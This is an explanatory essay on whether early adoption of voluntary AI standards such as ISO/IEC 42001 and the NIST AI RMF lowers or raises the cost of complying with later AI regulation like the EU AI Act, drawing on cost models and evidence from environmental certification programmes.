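# Does adopting voluntary standards early make later AI regulation cheaper or harder to meet?

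## Voluntary standards and how laws make use of them

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law requires a firm to follow when the firm adopts it. Several such standards for artificial intelligence have appeared since 2023, and governments are now writing binding rules on the same subjects, so companies must decide whether to adopt a standard early or wait for the law. For example, the EU AI Act treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, and its main requirements for that software will bind a firm selling it in the European Union from December 2027. Before then, the firm can pay an outside auditor to certify it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The firm would then be an early adopter, meaning one that follows a standard before a law on the same subject binds it. When the Act's requirements take effect, the firm may have already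 done much of the work. It may also find that the law requires different documents about different things, and that it has to undo some of what it built.

### Two standards and a law

A joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which the two bodies published in December 2023. Its scope clause covers any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI, "regardless of size, type and nature" (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023). The standard specifies a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation controls its work. To comply, a firm must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and have its managers review the results. An annex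 adds thirty-eight controls under nine objectives, by the count in Dhiman's *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Firms can obtain certification, an outside body's statement that a firm or product meets a standard. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) compares this to the certificates for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO 27001). A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

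The American counterpart is looser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress directed it to develop a voluntary framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern (set policy and responsibility), map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure (assess and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to act on, and do so). It is meant for organisations of any size in any sector, and they decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone, and Modulos' *NIST AI RMF*, a page from a vendor of AI governance software, warns that any "NIST AI RMF certification" on the market is a private training certificate. NIST also says firms may borrow "as many – or as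 few" of the suggestions in its companion Playbook as suit them, so two firms can both truthfully claim to follow the framework after doing very different amounts of work. According to the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

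The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the EU AI Act, a binding law, in June 2024. Its heaviest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Others appear on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, which focuses on the quality of its products. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal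 requirements. Providers of some systems do this themselves, while others need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. The Act offers no company-wide certificate like the one for ISO/IEC 42001. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

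Dhiman's comparison is most useful for showing that these three texts cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes. The NIST framework concerns the activity of managing risk over a system's life. The AI Act concerns a particular system, its intended purpose and the companies that supply and use it. A firm could run an exemplary management system and still sell a hiring tool whose accuracy falls short of the Act's requirements. So carry-over, the share of the law's requirements that earlier voluntary work already meets, is unlikely to be complete for either standard. ISO says that its standard "supports organizations in meeting regulatory requirements". This is plausible, but ISO sells the standard, and "supports" could describe a carry-over of ten per cent or ninety.

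### Six ways for a law to treat a standard

How much the work of meeting a voluntary standard helps a company comply with a later law depends partly on what the standard contains and partly on how lawmakers and regulators choose to use it. They have roughly six options.

A law can incorporate a voluntary standard by reference, which makes the standard compulsory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this for medical devices. Its revised quality rule, in effect since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for device makers' quality management systems, as the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* sets out. Manufacturers already working to that standard had most of the new rule's content in place before it bound them. However, the rule incorporates only the 2016 edition, and in its *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked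 Questions* the FDA promises only to evaluate any later one. A firm that updates to a later edition could therefore be following a different edition from the one the law requires.

European product law usually works through a presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write a harmonised standard when the European Commission requests one to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the legal effect comes from the citation, not the standard. The provider must still obey the law, but it can point to a shared method "instead of defending a proprietary approach line by line". An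 annex to each standard maps its clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants check the mapping.

EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a route to meeting the Act's article on quality management systems. As with any other such standard, following it gives a presumption of conformity only once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

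Applying harmonised standards can also determine whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Certain EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. An international certificate cannot replace these standards or specifications.

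A safe harbour protects a firm from liability or penalties if it followed a named standard. Colorado's original AI act of 2024 contained a version of this. Dhiman notes that the act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused firm has to prove. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, so a firm that had adopted either standard to qualify for the defence had to check whether the new act still offered it.

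A regulator can also give a weaker kind of credit by counting a firm's adherence to a standard when it sets the penalty for breaking the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires authorities setting a fine to consider, among other factors, whether the firm adhered to approved codes of conduct or approved certification schemes. The clause does not cover unapproved codes or schemes.

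Lawmakers can also ignore a standard. The AI Act attaches no legal consequence to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whereas Colorado's statute gave it some weight. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but that is not the same as a harmonised standard. A certified firm's practices may still overlap with the Act's requirements, but the firm must demonstrate this itself, requirement by requirement.

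Finally, a regulator can reject practices that a standard allowed. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, the trade association IAB Europe launched the Transparency and Consent Framework, a voluntary scheme for recording whether internet users agreed to let their data be used for advertising. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the scheme infringed the GDPR. Firms that had adopted it early to comply faced rework, which means changing or undoing earlier practices because the law demands something different.

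### Later cost and total cost

Whether early adoption saves money depends on when one starts counting. Later cost is what a firm spends on compliance once the law is settled or in force. Total cost is later cost plus everything the firm spent on the standard beforehand. Doing the same work in 2026 instead of 2028 will certainly lower later cost, because the spending moves out of the period being counted, but it will not necessarily lower total cost.

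Both figures have the same four components. Set-up is the one-off work of listing the firm's AI systems, writing policies, assigning responsibilities and making the first risk assessments. Upkeep is the staff time spent each year on records, training, internal audits and management reviews. Outside audit means the fees of certification bodies or notified bodies, plus the hours employees spend preparing for their audits. The last is rework, which a firm largely avoids if it waits for the final rules.

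A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let W be what it would cost a firm to meet the law starting from nothing. Let c be the carry-over, on the crude assumption that all the law's requirements cost about the same. An early adopter pays E to set up the standard, then k a year for upkeep and outside audit over the n years before the law applies, and finally R for rework. Leaving aside running costs after the law arrives, the comparison is:

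| | Firm that waits | Early adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Later cost | W | (1 − c)W + R |
| Total cost | W | E + nk + (1 − c)W + R |

Early adoption lowers later cost whenever rework (R) costs less than the work carried over (cW). It lowers total cost only if E + nk + R is less than cW, which is a much harder condition to meet.

Suppose, with invented figures, that complying with the law would cost an unprepared firm €1,000,000 and that the standard covers 40% of that cost. An early adopter spends €350,000 on set-up and €75,000 a year for two years. When the law applies, it spends another €650,000, made up of the remaining €600,000 and €50,000 of rework. This later cost is 35% lower than the unprepared firm's, but the early adopter's total cost is €1,150,000, or 15% more than if it had waited. An advertisement for certification could accurately cite the 35% saving while leaving out the earlier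 spending.

Early adoption lowers total cost only if doing the carried-over work early saves enough to cover the upkeep, the audits and any rework. It might, because staff who learn without a deadline may make fewer expensive mistakes, and consultants may charge less before every other firm needs them. But each year that legislators postpone the law adds another k to the cost. Firms can also add to their own costs by duplicating work. Dhiman describes companies that run certification, internal risk management and legal compliance separately, with duplicate controls and records in each. This is evidence of how companies organise themselves, not of cost, but it suggests that requirements that overlap on paper may not save money in practice.

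This sum leaves out some benefits of a standard. A certificate may win a customer who insists on one, and a safe harbour or a reduced fine lowers a firm's expected losses without reducing the cost of compliance. These can be good reasons to adopt a standard early even when doing so raises the total cost of compliance.

There are three positions on what early adoption does. The first is that early adopters pay less, because a good standard already covers most of what a sensible law will require. The second is that they pay twice, once for the standard and again for the law, and that lock-in (past investment that makes it costly to change to a different practice) raises the cost of complying with the law. The third is that early adoption changes the law itself, because lawmakers borrow from practices already in use, so firms that adopt early help to decide what everyone will later have to do.

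## The case that early adopters pay less

Organisations that recommend adopting ISO/IEC 42001 now tend to describe waiting as the expensive choice. In *Why Early Adoption of ISO 42001 Matters*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that waiting for clearer rules "actually creates greater risk". ISACA, a professional association that sells credentials, calls the standard a "pre-compliance toolkit" but warns firms that it "will never be your legal shield". Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, and its British counterpart, BSI, both sell certification. NSAI tells prospective customers that early adopters place themselves "ahead of evolving regulatory demands". BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) describes EN 18286, the European standard written for the AI Act, as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001.

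Some governments make a similar argument. In October 2023 Singapore and the United States published a "crosswalk", a table that matches Singapore's AI Verify testing framework to NIST's framework. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) predicted in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that the table would "reduce compliance costs", and the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's regulator set up, gives the same aim. Singapore was promoting its own framework, and it expressed this hope without reporting any measured savings.

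Supporters of early adoption argue that any sensible AI law will require a firm to know which AI systems it has, who is responsible for them, what could go wrong and what happened when something did. A firm that cannot answer those questions will have to do the work eventually, they say, whatever the law's final wording, so it may as well start while there is time to do it properly. They can also point out that vendors put the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act at 70–80%, and that the FDA estimated its adoption of ISO 13485 would save device makers money.

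### Where the savings would come from

Much of the argument rests on controls that several sets of rules share, such as an inventory of AI systems, a register of their risks, logs and a procedure for incidents. INCITS's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 and NIST AI RMF* (2025), from an American standards committee, compares NIST's framework with ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for assessing an AI system's effects on people. It matches the standard's clauses on recording and monitoring to the part of NIST's govern function that deals with risk policies, and its clauses on responsibilities and approval to the part on accountability. A firm that has appointed someone to approve its assessments has therefore made some progress towards meeting both texts. But the committee matched headings, and a record that satisfies one text may lack details that the other requires.

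Shared controls lower later costs, but their effect on total cost is less certain, because a firm that waits for the first law can also build one inventory and reuse it for the next. The early adopter comes out ahead only if the firm that waited would have built a separate system for each law. The American chemical industry's trade association runs Responsible Care, a voluntary programme on safety and pollution, and many members also wanted certification to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the association introduced a combined certificate so that one audit could serve for both. This saved duplicate work, but the saving came from combining the schemes, not from joining either of them early.

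Vidovic and colleagues also cite figures showing that laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Members had evidently been doing many things before the law required them, and most of that work was not wasted. However, these figures measure how much of the voluntary work the law came to require. Carry-over could still have been small if the law also required a great deal that was never in the programme. Some members will also have paid for upkeep for as long as fourteen years before the law required it.

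Staff also get better at the work with practice. The cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 American law on financial controls, fell after the first years, which is consistent with firms learning. Darnall and Edwards (2006), in *Predicting the cost of environmental management system adoption*, found that facilities with stronger existing capabilities paid less to adopt these systems. If a voluntary standard builds those capabilities, it could lower total cost as well as later cost. In the invented example above, the early adopter paid €150,000 more in total than the firm that waited, and its remaining legal work, excluding rework, cost €600,000. If experience cut that €600,000 by 25%, the two firms' totals would be equal. A 25% saving is not absurd, but the firm that waits also learns from the templates and mistakes of earlier adopters.

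Starting early also spreads the work over several years, so a firm has less help to buy at the deadline, when every competitor wants it too. *Voluntary vs Mandatory Adoption of ISO 42001*, a page from the compliance software seller ISMS.online, warns, "Once the rush starts, costs and terms are set by others." A shortage of auditors and consultants would raise the total cost of waiting, but early adopters would also pay the higher prices for any work they had left. With the same invented figures and no gain from learning, prices would have to rise by about 43% at the deadline before early adoption became cheaper. Early adopters that need a notified body must still hire one. The warning about a rush is a seller's prediction, and data on fees would be needed to support it.

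Having records ready when an authority asks for them lowers later costs because staff do not have to reconstruct old decisions. It lowers total cost only if reconstruction would have cost more than years of record-keeping. When reconstruction would be impossible, as with logs that nobody kept, the benefit is mainly a smaller risk of penalties or delay. For *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine American environmental regulators about ISO 14001 in 2003 and 2004. All nine took certification as a sign of some commitment, but one said that very few regulators would give certified plants "an auto pass". Good records can also hurt a firm. Potoski and Prakash note that outside audits may uncover violations, which regulators may then punish, and that only about half of US states offered legal protection to firms that promptly disclosed and corrected violations.

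Winning customers before regulation arrives doesn't reduce a firm's later or total compliance costs, but the extra income can cover them. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification. Potoski and Prakash cite a cost of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility for setting up the system and having it audited, which one large contract could easily cover. The advantage shrinks as more firms become certified, but ISMS.online puts the number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 at under 500 in early 2026, so certification may still help a firm stand out for now.

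A firm that wants only the internal savings may not need a certificate. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2012) finds that complete but uncertified systems have environmental benefits equivalent to those of certified ones. ISACA likewise advises that following ISO/IEC 42001 without certification may be enough for some firms.

### The selection problem

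If early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 turn out to spend less on complying with the AI Act than other firms do, that would not show that the standard saved them money, because well-run firms are likelier to adopt standards in the first place. Suppose well-run firms would spend €600,000 on compliance and other firms €1,000,000, whether or not they adopted the standard. If only the well-run firms adopt it, adopters will spend €400,000 less than non-adopters even though the standard saved them nothing. This concern is more than theoretical, because Darnall and Edwards found that the most capable firms pay the least to adopt, which gives them the most reason to do so.

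The bias can also make a programme look worse than it is in a plain comparison, because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, firms may join when they find it hard to cut pollution and want help. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico*, a study of some 59,000 facilities, shows that this happens. It reports that a regulatory fine roughly doubled a plant's likelihood of ISO 14001 certification for three years.

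Environmental programmes are a good place to study the problem because American authorities have recorded violations and emissions at individual plants for decades. Researchers can use these records to compare firms with similar histories, or to follow the same firm before and after it joins a programme. They can also look for an instrument, which is something that pushes a firm to join but has no direct effect on the result they are measuring. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join the Responsible Care programme, but it would not directly cut pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is a more likely cause.

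### ISO 14001 and air-pollution law

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certification by the end of 2001. They first estimated how likely each facility was to get certified, using its size, inspections, emissions, past compliance and surroundings. They then estimated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility was out of compliance with clean-air rules, correcting for that likelihood and for its record in 1995 and 1996. They used the quantity of toxic emissions as their instrument, arguing that it should not directly affect a plant's legal status because the rules mostly govern equipment and procedures.

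Certification reduced the time plants spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. Before statistical adjustment, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, so most of the estimated effect comes from the adjustment. The adjustment is at least plausible, because the plants that joined were not simply the best-run ones. Plants with middling records were the most likely to join, while those always or never in compliance mostly stayed out. The benefit was also somewhat smaller among plants with perfect past records, which had less to gain.

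This is the best result available to those who expect early adopters to pay less, but it has limits. Some plants may have been certified partway through the period in which Potoski and Prakash measured compliance. More importantly, the clean-air rules were already in force when ISO 14001 appeared in 1996, so the plants were using a voluntary standard to comply with existing law, whereas an early adopter of an AI standard has to prepare for a law that may still change. Potoski and Prakash also measured time out of compliance rather than cost, and a plant can reduce that time by spending more.

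### Responsible Care and the role of outside audits

The chemical industry's experience was less encouraging. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It compared each plant's toxicity-weighted emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

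Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale of relative emissions, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in annual improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this was a weak test because few firms joined or left in those years. Using instrumental variables and data up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

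The usual explanation for the contrast is that ISO 14001 certification involves outside audits and Responsible Care did not. Potoski and Prakash suggest that auditors stop members from shirking, and King and Lenox suspected that a programme needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". If this is right, ISO/IEC 42001 certification should be worth more than a firm's own statement that it follows the NIST framework.

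Responsible Care later provided a direct test when it made outside certification, modelled on ISO 14001, compulsory from 2005. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of the change on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents either. Yet the programme may have reduced accidents before it had any outside audits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented accidents, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the method, at 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year using instrumental variables and 0.66 using matched plants.

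ISO 14001 itself did not always work, even with auditors. In *Does eco-certification boost regulatory compliance in developing countries*, Blackman (2012) used data on more than 80,000 facilities to match certified plants in Mexico with similar uncertified ones, and found that regulators later fined both equally often. Outside audits alone therefore look like a weak explanation, and results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A management system could well help a plant keep its permits in order, which counts towards compliance, without making its production cleaner. This would be mildly good news for early adopters of AI standards, since much of the AI Act's burden is documentation, but none of these researchers measured what compliance cost.

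### What would have to be observed

To show that early adopters pay less in total, researchers would need spending records, including staff time, that start before the law applies, because a survey taken after the deadline would miss the earlier spending. They would also need companies that adopted the standard early for some reason other than already being well run. Suppliers whose largest customer suddenly demanded ISO/IEC 42001 certification would be good candidates, if researchers could compare them with similar suppliers whose customers didn't demand it.

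The accounts should also show where the savings came from. Early adopters would need fewer hours to meet the law's remaining requirements, and authorities would have to accept their existing records with little rework. Spreading the work out would save money only if consultants and auditors charged more near the deadline.

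## The case that early adopters pay twice

The opposing argument is that a firm that adopts a standard before the law applies pays to meet the standard, then pays again to comply with the law, and may have to undo some of its earlier work. This could be true even if ISO/IEC 42001 is a good standard, as long as it was designed for a different purpose than the law. In that case, less of the work carries over than the standard's supporters expect, more has to be redone, and years of maintaining the standard do very little to help the firm comply with the law.

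A firm could pay twice in four ways. The standard may cover something different from what the law covers. It may define important terms differently, so that the firm has to redo its documents. Tools, contracts and staff habits built around the standard may be expensive to change. Finally, managers may believe that a certificate means they have finished, and so start preparing for the law too late.

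### One organisation, many products

ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations and the AI Act covers particular systems, so a certified firm still has work to do on each high-risk product. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards for the Act must cover systems and products as well as organisations. On accuracy, for example, the Centre expects a provider to choose suitable metrics and thresholds for its system and to justify the choice.

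This problem gets worse as a firm sells more high-risk products. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law requires €200,000 of work on the organisation and €100,000 on each high-risk product, and that the standard covers all the organisational work but none of the product work. The standard would then cover two thirds of the compliance cost for a firm with one such product, but only a fifth for a firm with eight.

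The best evidence for the sceptics comes from the European Commission, which decides which standards to cite in the Official Journal. Its *General FAQ* says that ISO/IEC 42001's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, and that the Commission requested a new standard for this reason. BSI nevertheless describes that new standard, EN 18286, as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001. Both could be right if the two standards have a similar structure but different requirements within it. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would then keep its committees and review meetings but rewrite much of what they review.

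### Different meanings of risk

Risk is the clearest case of a term that changes meaning. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and organisations usually judge that effect against their own objectives. A firm might rate its hiring tool as low-risk because lawsuits are rare and it has insurance. Under the Act, it has to consider the applicants the tool wrongly rejects, whose chance of being harmed does not depend on the firm's insurance.

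A firm that corrects its risk register may also have to repeat data checks and tests that it chose based on the old list of risks. The Joint Research Centre expected standards for the Act to tie data checks to the risks a provider has identified, and to require tests showing that its safeguards work.

However, a careful adopter of ISO/IEC 42001 will already have some of the material needed to comply with the Act, because the standard requires firms to assess how their systems affect people. Bisconti and Galisai point out that many of the processes the Act calls for already appear in management-system standards, and they want European standards to reuse international clauses where possible. Even the Joint Research Centre thought that existing security controls would partly apply, and that international work on transparency could be a "solid foundation". Early adopters will probably have to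 redo the most work in risk management and data, where the Centre found the existing standards furthest from the law.

### Lock-in

Economists developed the idea of lock-in to explain why people keep using a technology when a better one seems to be available. The best-known example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which asked why typists still used the QWERTY keyboard when August Dvorak had patented a supposedly faster layout in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that the added speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

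David gave three reasons. Typists and machines had to match, so the value of each depended on the other (he called this technical interrelatedness). Each layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it (an economy of scale). And typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so the investment in learning it was nearly irreversible. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they fitted them to typists, who could not change their habits.

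Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) turned the idea into a model, which also works for standards. Suppose that some firms prefer standard A and others prefer standard B, and that each adopter makes a standard more useful to the next one, because more auditors and software become available for it. A firm that prefers A gets a value of *a* + *r*·*n*<sub>A</sub> from adopting A and *b* + *r*·*n*<sub>B</sub> from adopting B. Here *a* is larger than *b*, *n* is the number of earlier adopters of each standard, and *r* is what each of them adds. The firm will choose B in spite of its preference once

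*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

Suppose a firm's preference for A is worth €10,000 to it, and each earlier adopter of an option makes that option worth €500 more. The firm switches to B when B leads by more than 20 adopters. After that, every firm chooses B and the lead keeps growing. Firms arrive in a random order, so chance can decide the winner. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur stresses that the winner may not be the efficient choice and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

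Arthur's model is about whole markets, but a single firm can get stuck too. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lived equipment. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, describe how people repeat a routine that works and build other routines around it, until the organisation can no longer easily abandon it. This becomes a problem when circumstances change and the routine stops being useful. For an early adopter of an AI standard, the new law would be that change. A vendor could alter a field in the firm's compliance software in an afternoon, but the firm would still have to retrain its reviewers and renegotiate contracts that refer to the old documents.

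The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both the theory of lock-in and its famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argued that economists were using "path dependence" for three different situations. An old choice may be costly to reverse but still good. It may have turned out badly, though nobody could have known better at the time. Or people may have made it, or kept to it, despite knowing of a better option they could feasibly have taken. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but think only the last is a market failure. They expect it to be rare, because anyone who knows of the better option can make money by helping others switch. Laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan support them.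 Hossain and Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

This criticism weakens lock-in as a theory of markets more than it weakens the claim that early adopters pay twice. A firm has to pay for rework whether or not it could have foreseen the need. Typists could keep QWERTY, but a firm cannot keep a practice that the law forbids, so lock-in would raise the cost of rework rather than hold the firm to the old practice permanently. Liebowitz and Margolis's distinction is still useful for judging a decision to adopt early. A firm that sought certification in early 2024, before the Act was adopted, could not have known how well the standard would fit the Act. A firm that seeks certification today purely to satisfy the Act can read the Commission's opinion first.

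For now, lock-in to ISO/IEC 42001 is probably weak, because the standard is three years old and few organisations have certification. David thought QWERTY's position was far from secure in the early 1880s, when there were perhaps 5,000 typewriters in the United States. Lock-in may matter more for a large firm that has built the standard into its purchasing and training than for the market as a whole.

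### False confidence

Managers may also mistake a certificate for compliance. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, Adam Leon Smith warns against the "common error" of treating all European standards as equivalent. The error is easy to make with ISO/IEC 42001, which is now a European standard but not a harmonised one. The NIST framework is even further from supporting a presumption of conformity, since the Joint Research Centre notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot do so.

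A firm that makes this mistake loses time and then has to rush the remaining work, though it may not have to undo anything. But Smith's warning is evidence only that people confuse the categories, not that certified firms prepare later than others. Managers could just as well learn from a certification audit how much they have left to do.

### The value of waiting

Even a firm that expects the standard to be useful may do better to wait. Economists call this the option value of waiting, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analyze in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The argument applies when a firm cannot recover the money it spends and can delay the decision until it knows more. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide against the investment later, and should count that loss as part of the cost.

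*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm loses the first year's sales. Waiting is worth more because the firm avoids building the factory if the price falls to $50.

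Spending on a voluntary standard fits the first condition well, because a firm can't resell its old risk register or recover its audit fees. A firm that waits for the final rules can build directly to them and may never need the voluntary standard. It can also watch how regulators treat the firms that go first. Those firms sometimes have a harder time, as makers of the first medical devices of a new kind did when they sought approval in the United States.

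The comparison is limited because Pindyck's firm can decide not to build, whereas a firm that sells high-risk AI in the EU must eventually comply or leave the market. Waiting only helps that firm avoid work that turns out to be wrong, so the value of waiting depends on how much a particular task could change. The Act has been law since 2024, and much of the remaining uncertainty is about the harmonised standards and how authorities will enforce the rules. A firm will need a list of its AI systems under almost any version of the rules, so it gains little by delaying that task. It has more reason to delay choosing a format for technical documentation. The decision to wait also depends on cost. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642.

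Waiting also has drawbacks. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI and concluded that these organisations would have about six months to implement the harmonised standards but needed at least twelve. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, and the EU has since postponed the deadlines, but a firm that waits for late standards can still run out of time. The predicted rush for auditors and consultants also has some support in theory. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled firms facing an uncertain tax change and found that they stop investing until the government settles the policy, then start their shelved projects in a burst. Each firm needs a break-even calculation to tell whether these drawbacks outweigh the option value.

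### What firms do when rules are uncertain

Power companies are a good test of the theory because pollution-control equipment is expensive and hard to resell. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten limits on sulphur dioxide from coal plants in the eastern states from 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas went to court to be left out. Until the court ruled in December 2008, plant owners in those three states were less sure than others that the rule would apply to them.

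Dorsey (2019), in *Waiting for the Courts*, compared the two groups before and after the announcement. The less certain plants installed less capital-intensive equipment and cut their pollution by 13% less. As Dorsey explains in an earlier draft, *Waiting on the Courts* (2017), they tended to buy emissions permits or switch to cleaner coal, choices they could reverse. The court then excused Minnesota but not Florida or Texas, where plants became more likely to install scrubbers, the expensive equipment they had put off.

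This is what the theory predicts, but Dorsey estimates that the uncertainty raised compliance costs by $124 million because it delayed efficient investments. That does not prove that the plants were wrong to wait, since Minnesota's plants would have gained nothing under the rule from scrubbers they turned out not to need. Plants that acted early could also lose their reward. Those that cut emissions before 2010 could save their spare permits for later, but the programme that replaced the rule in 2014 did not accept them, which contributed to a collapse in permit prices.

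A later American rule on toxic emissions from coal plants produced similar doubts. According to *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, generators at one point put the chance of enforcement at 43%, and resolving that uncertainty early would have raised their profits by $1.39 billion. For both rules, much of the cost came from the government's delay, and firms could not have avoided all of it by timing their investments better.

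*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) found that companies generating 80% of Germany's power did not necessarily postpone investments while the rules of the EU's carbon market were unsettled. Some invested to secure resources that would help them compete, some to build on resources they already had, and some in response to pressure from outside institutions. In a 2017 survey by the German Economic Institute in Cologne, reported by Clean Energy Wire, 9.1% of firms said they had postponed investment because of energy policy. The figure was 36.2% among firms with a turnover above €50 million, so even most of these larger firms had gone ahead or had nothing to postpone.

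The kind of investment may explain some of the difference. *Waiting or Acting* reports that polluting American firms responded to uncertain environmental rules by doing more green research, perhaps because research gives a firm more options later, while a scrubber commits it to one. But this doesn't explain everything, because *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* shows that Chinese firms did less green research when subsidies became less certain. Subsidies are a reward rather than a burden like the American rules.

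An AI company could copy the coal plants by starting with work that is cheap to change, such as an inventory and a draft risk register, and leaving certification until later. However, most of this research tracks when firms invested and provides little evidence on whether early investors paid more in total than those that waited.

### Evidence of paying twice

To show that early adopters pay twice, researchers would need cases in which a regulator rejected practices that a standard had permitted. The Belgian ruling against the advertising industry's consent framework is one example. A law that only requires more than the standard does is weaker evidence, because the firm can keep its earlier work and add to it. Researchers would also have to rule out cases in which the standard was sound but the firm followed it badly.

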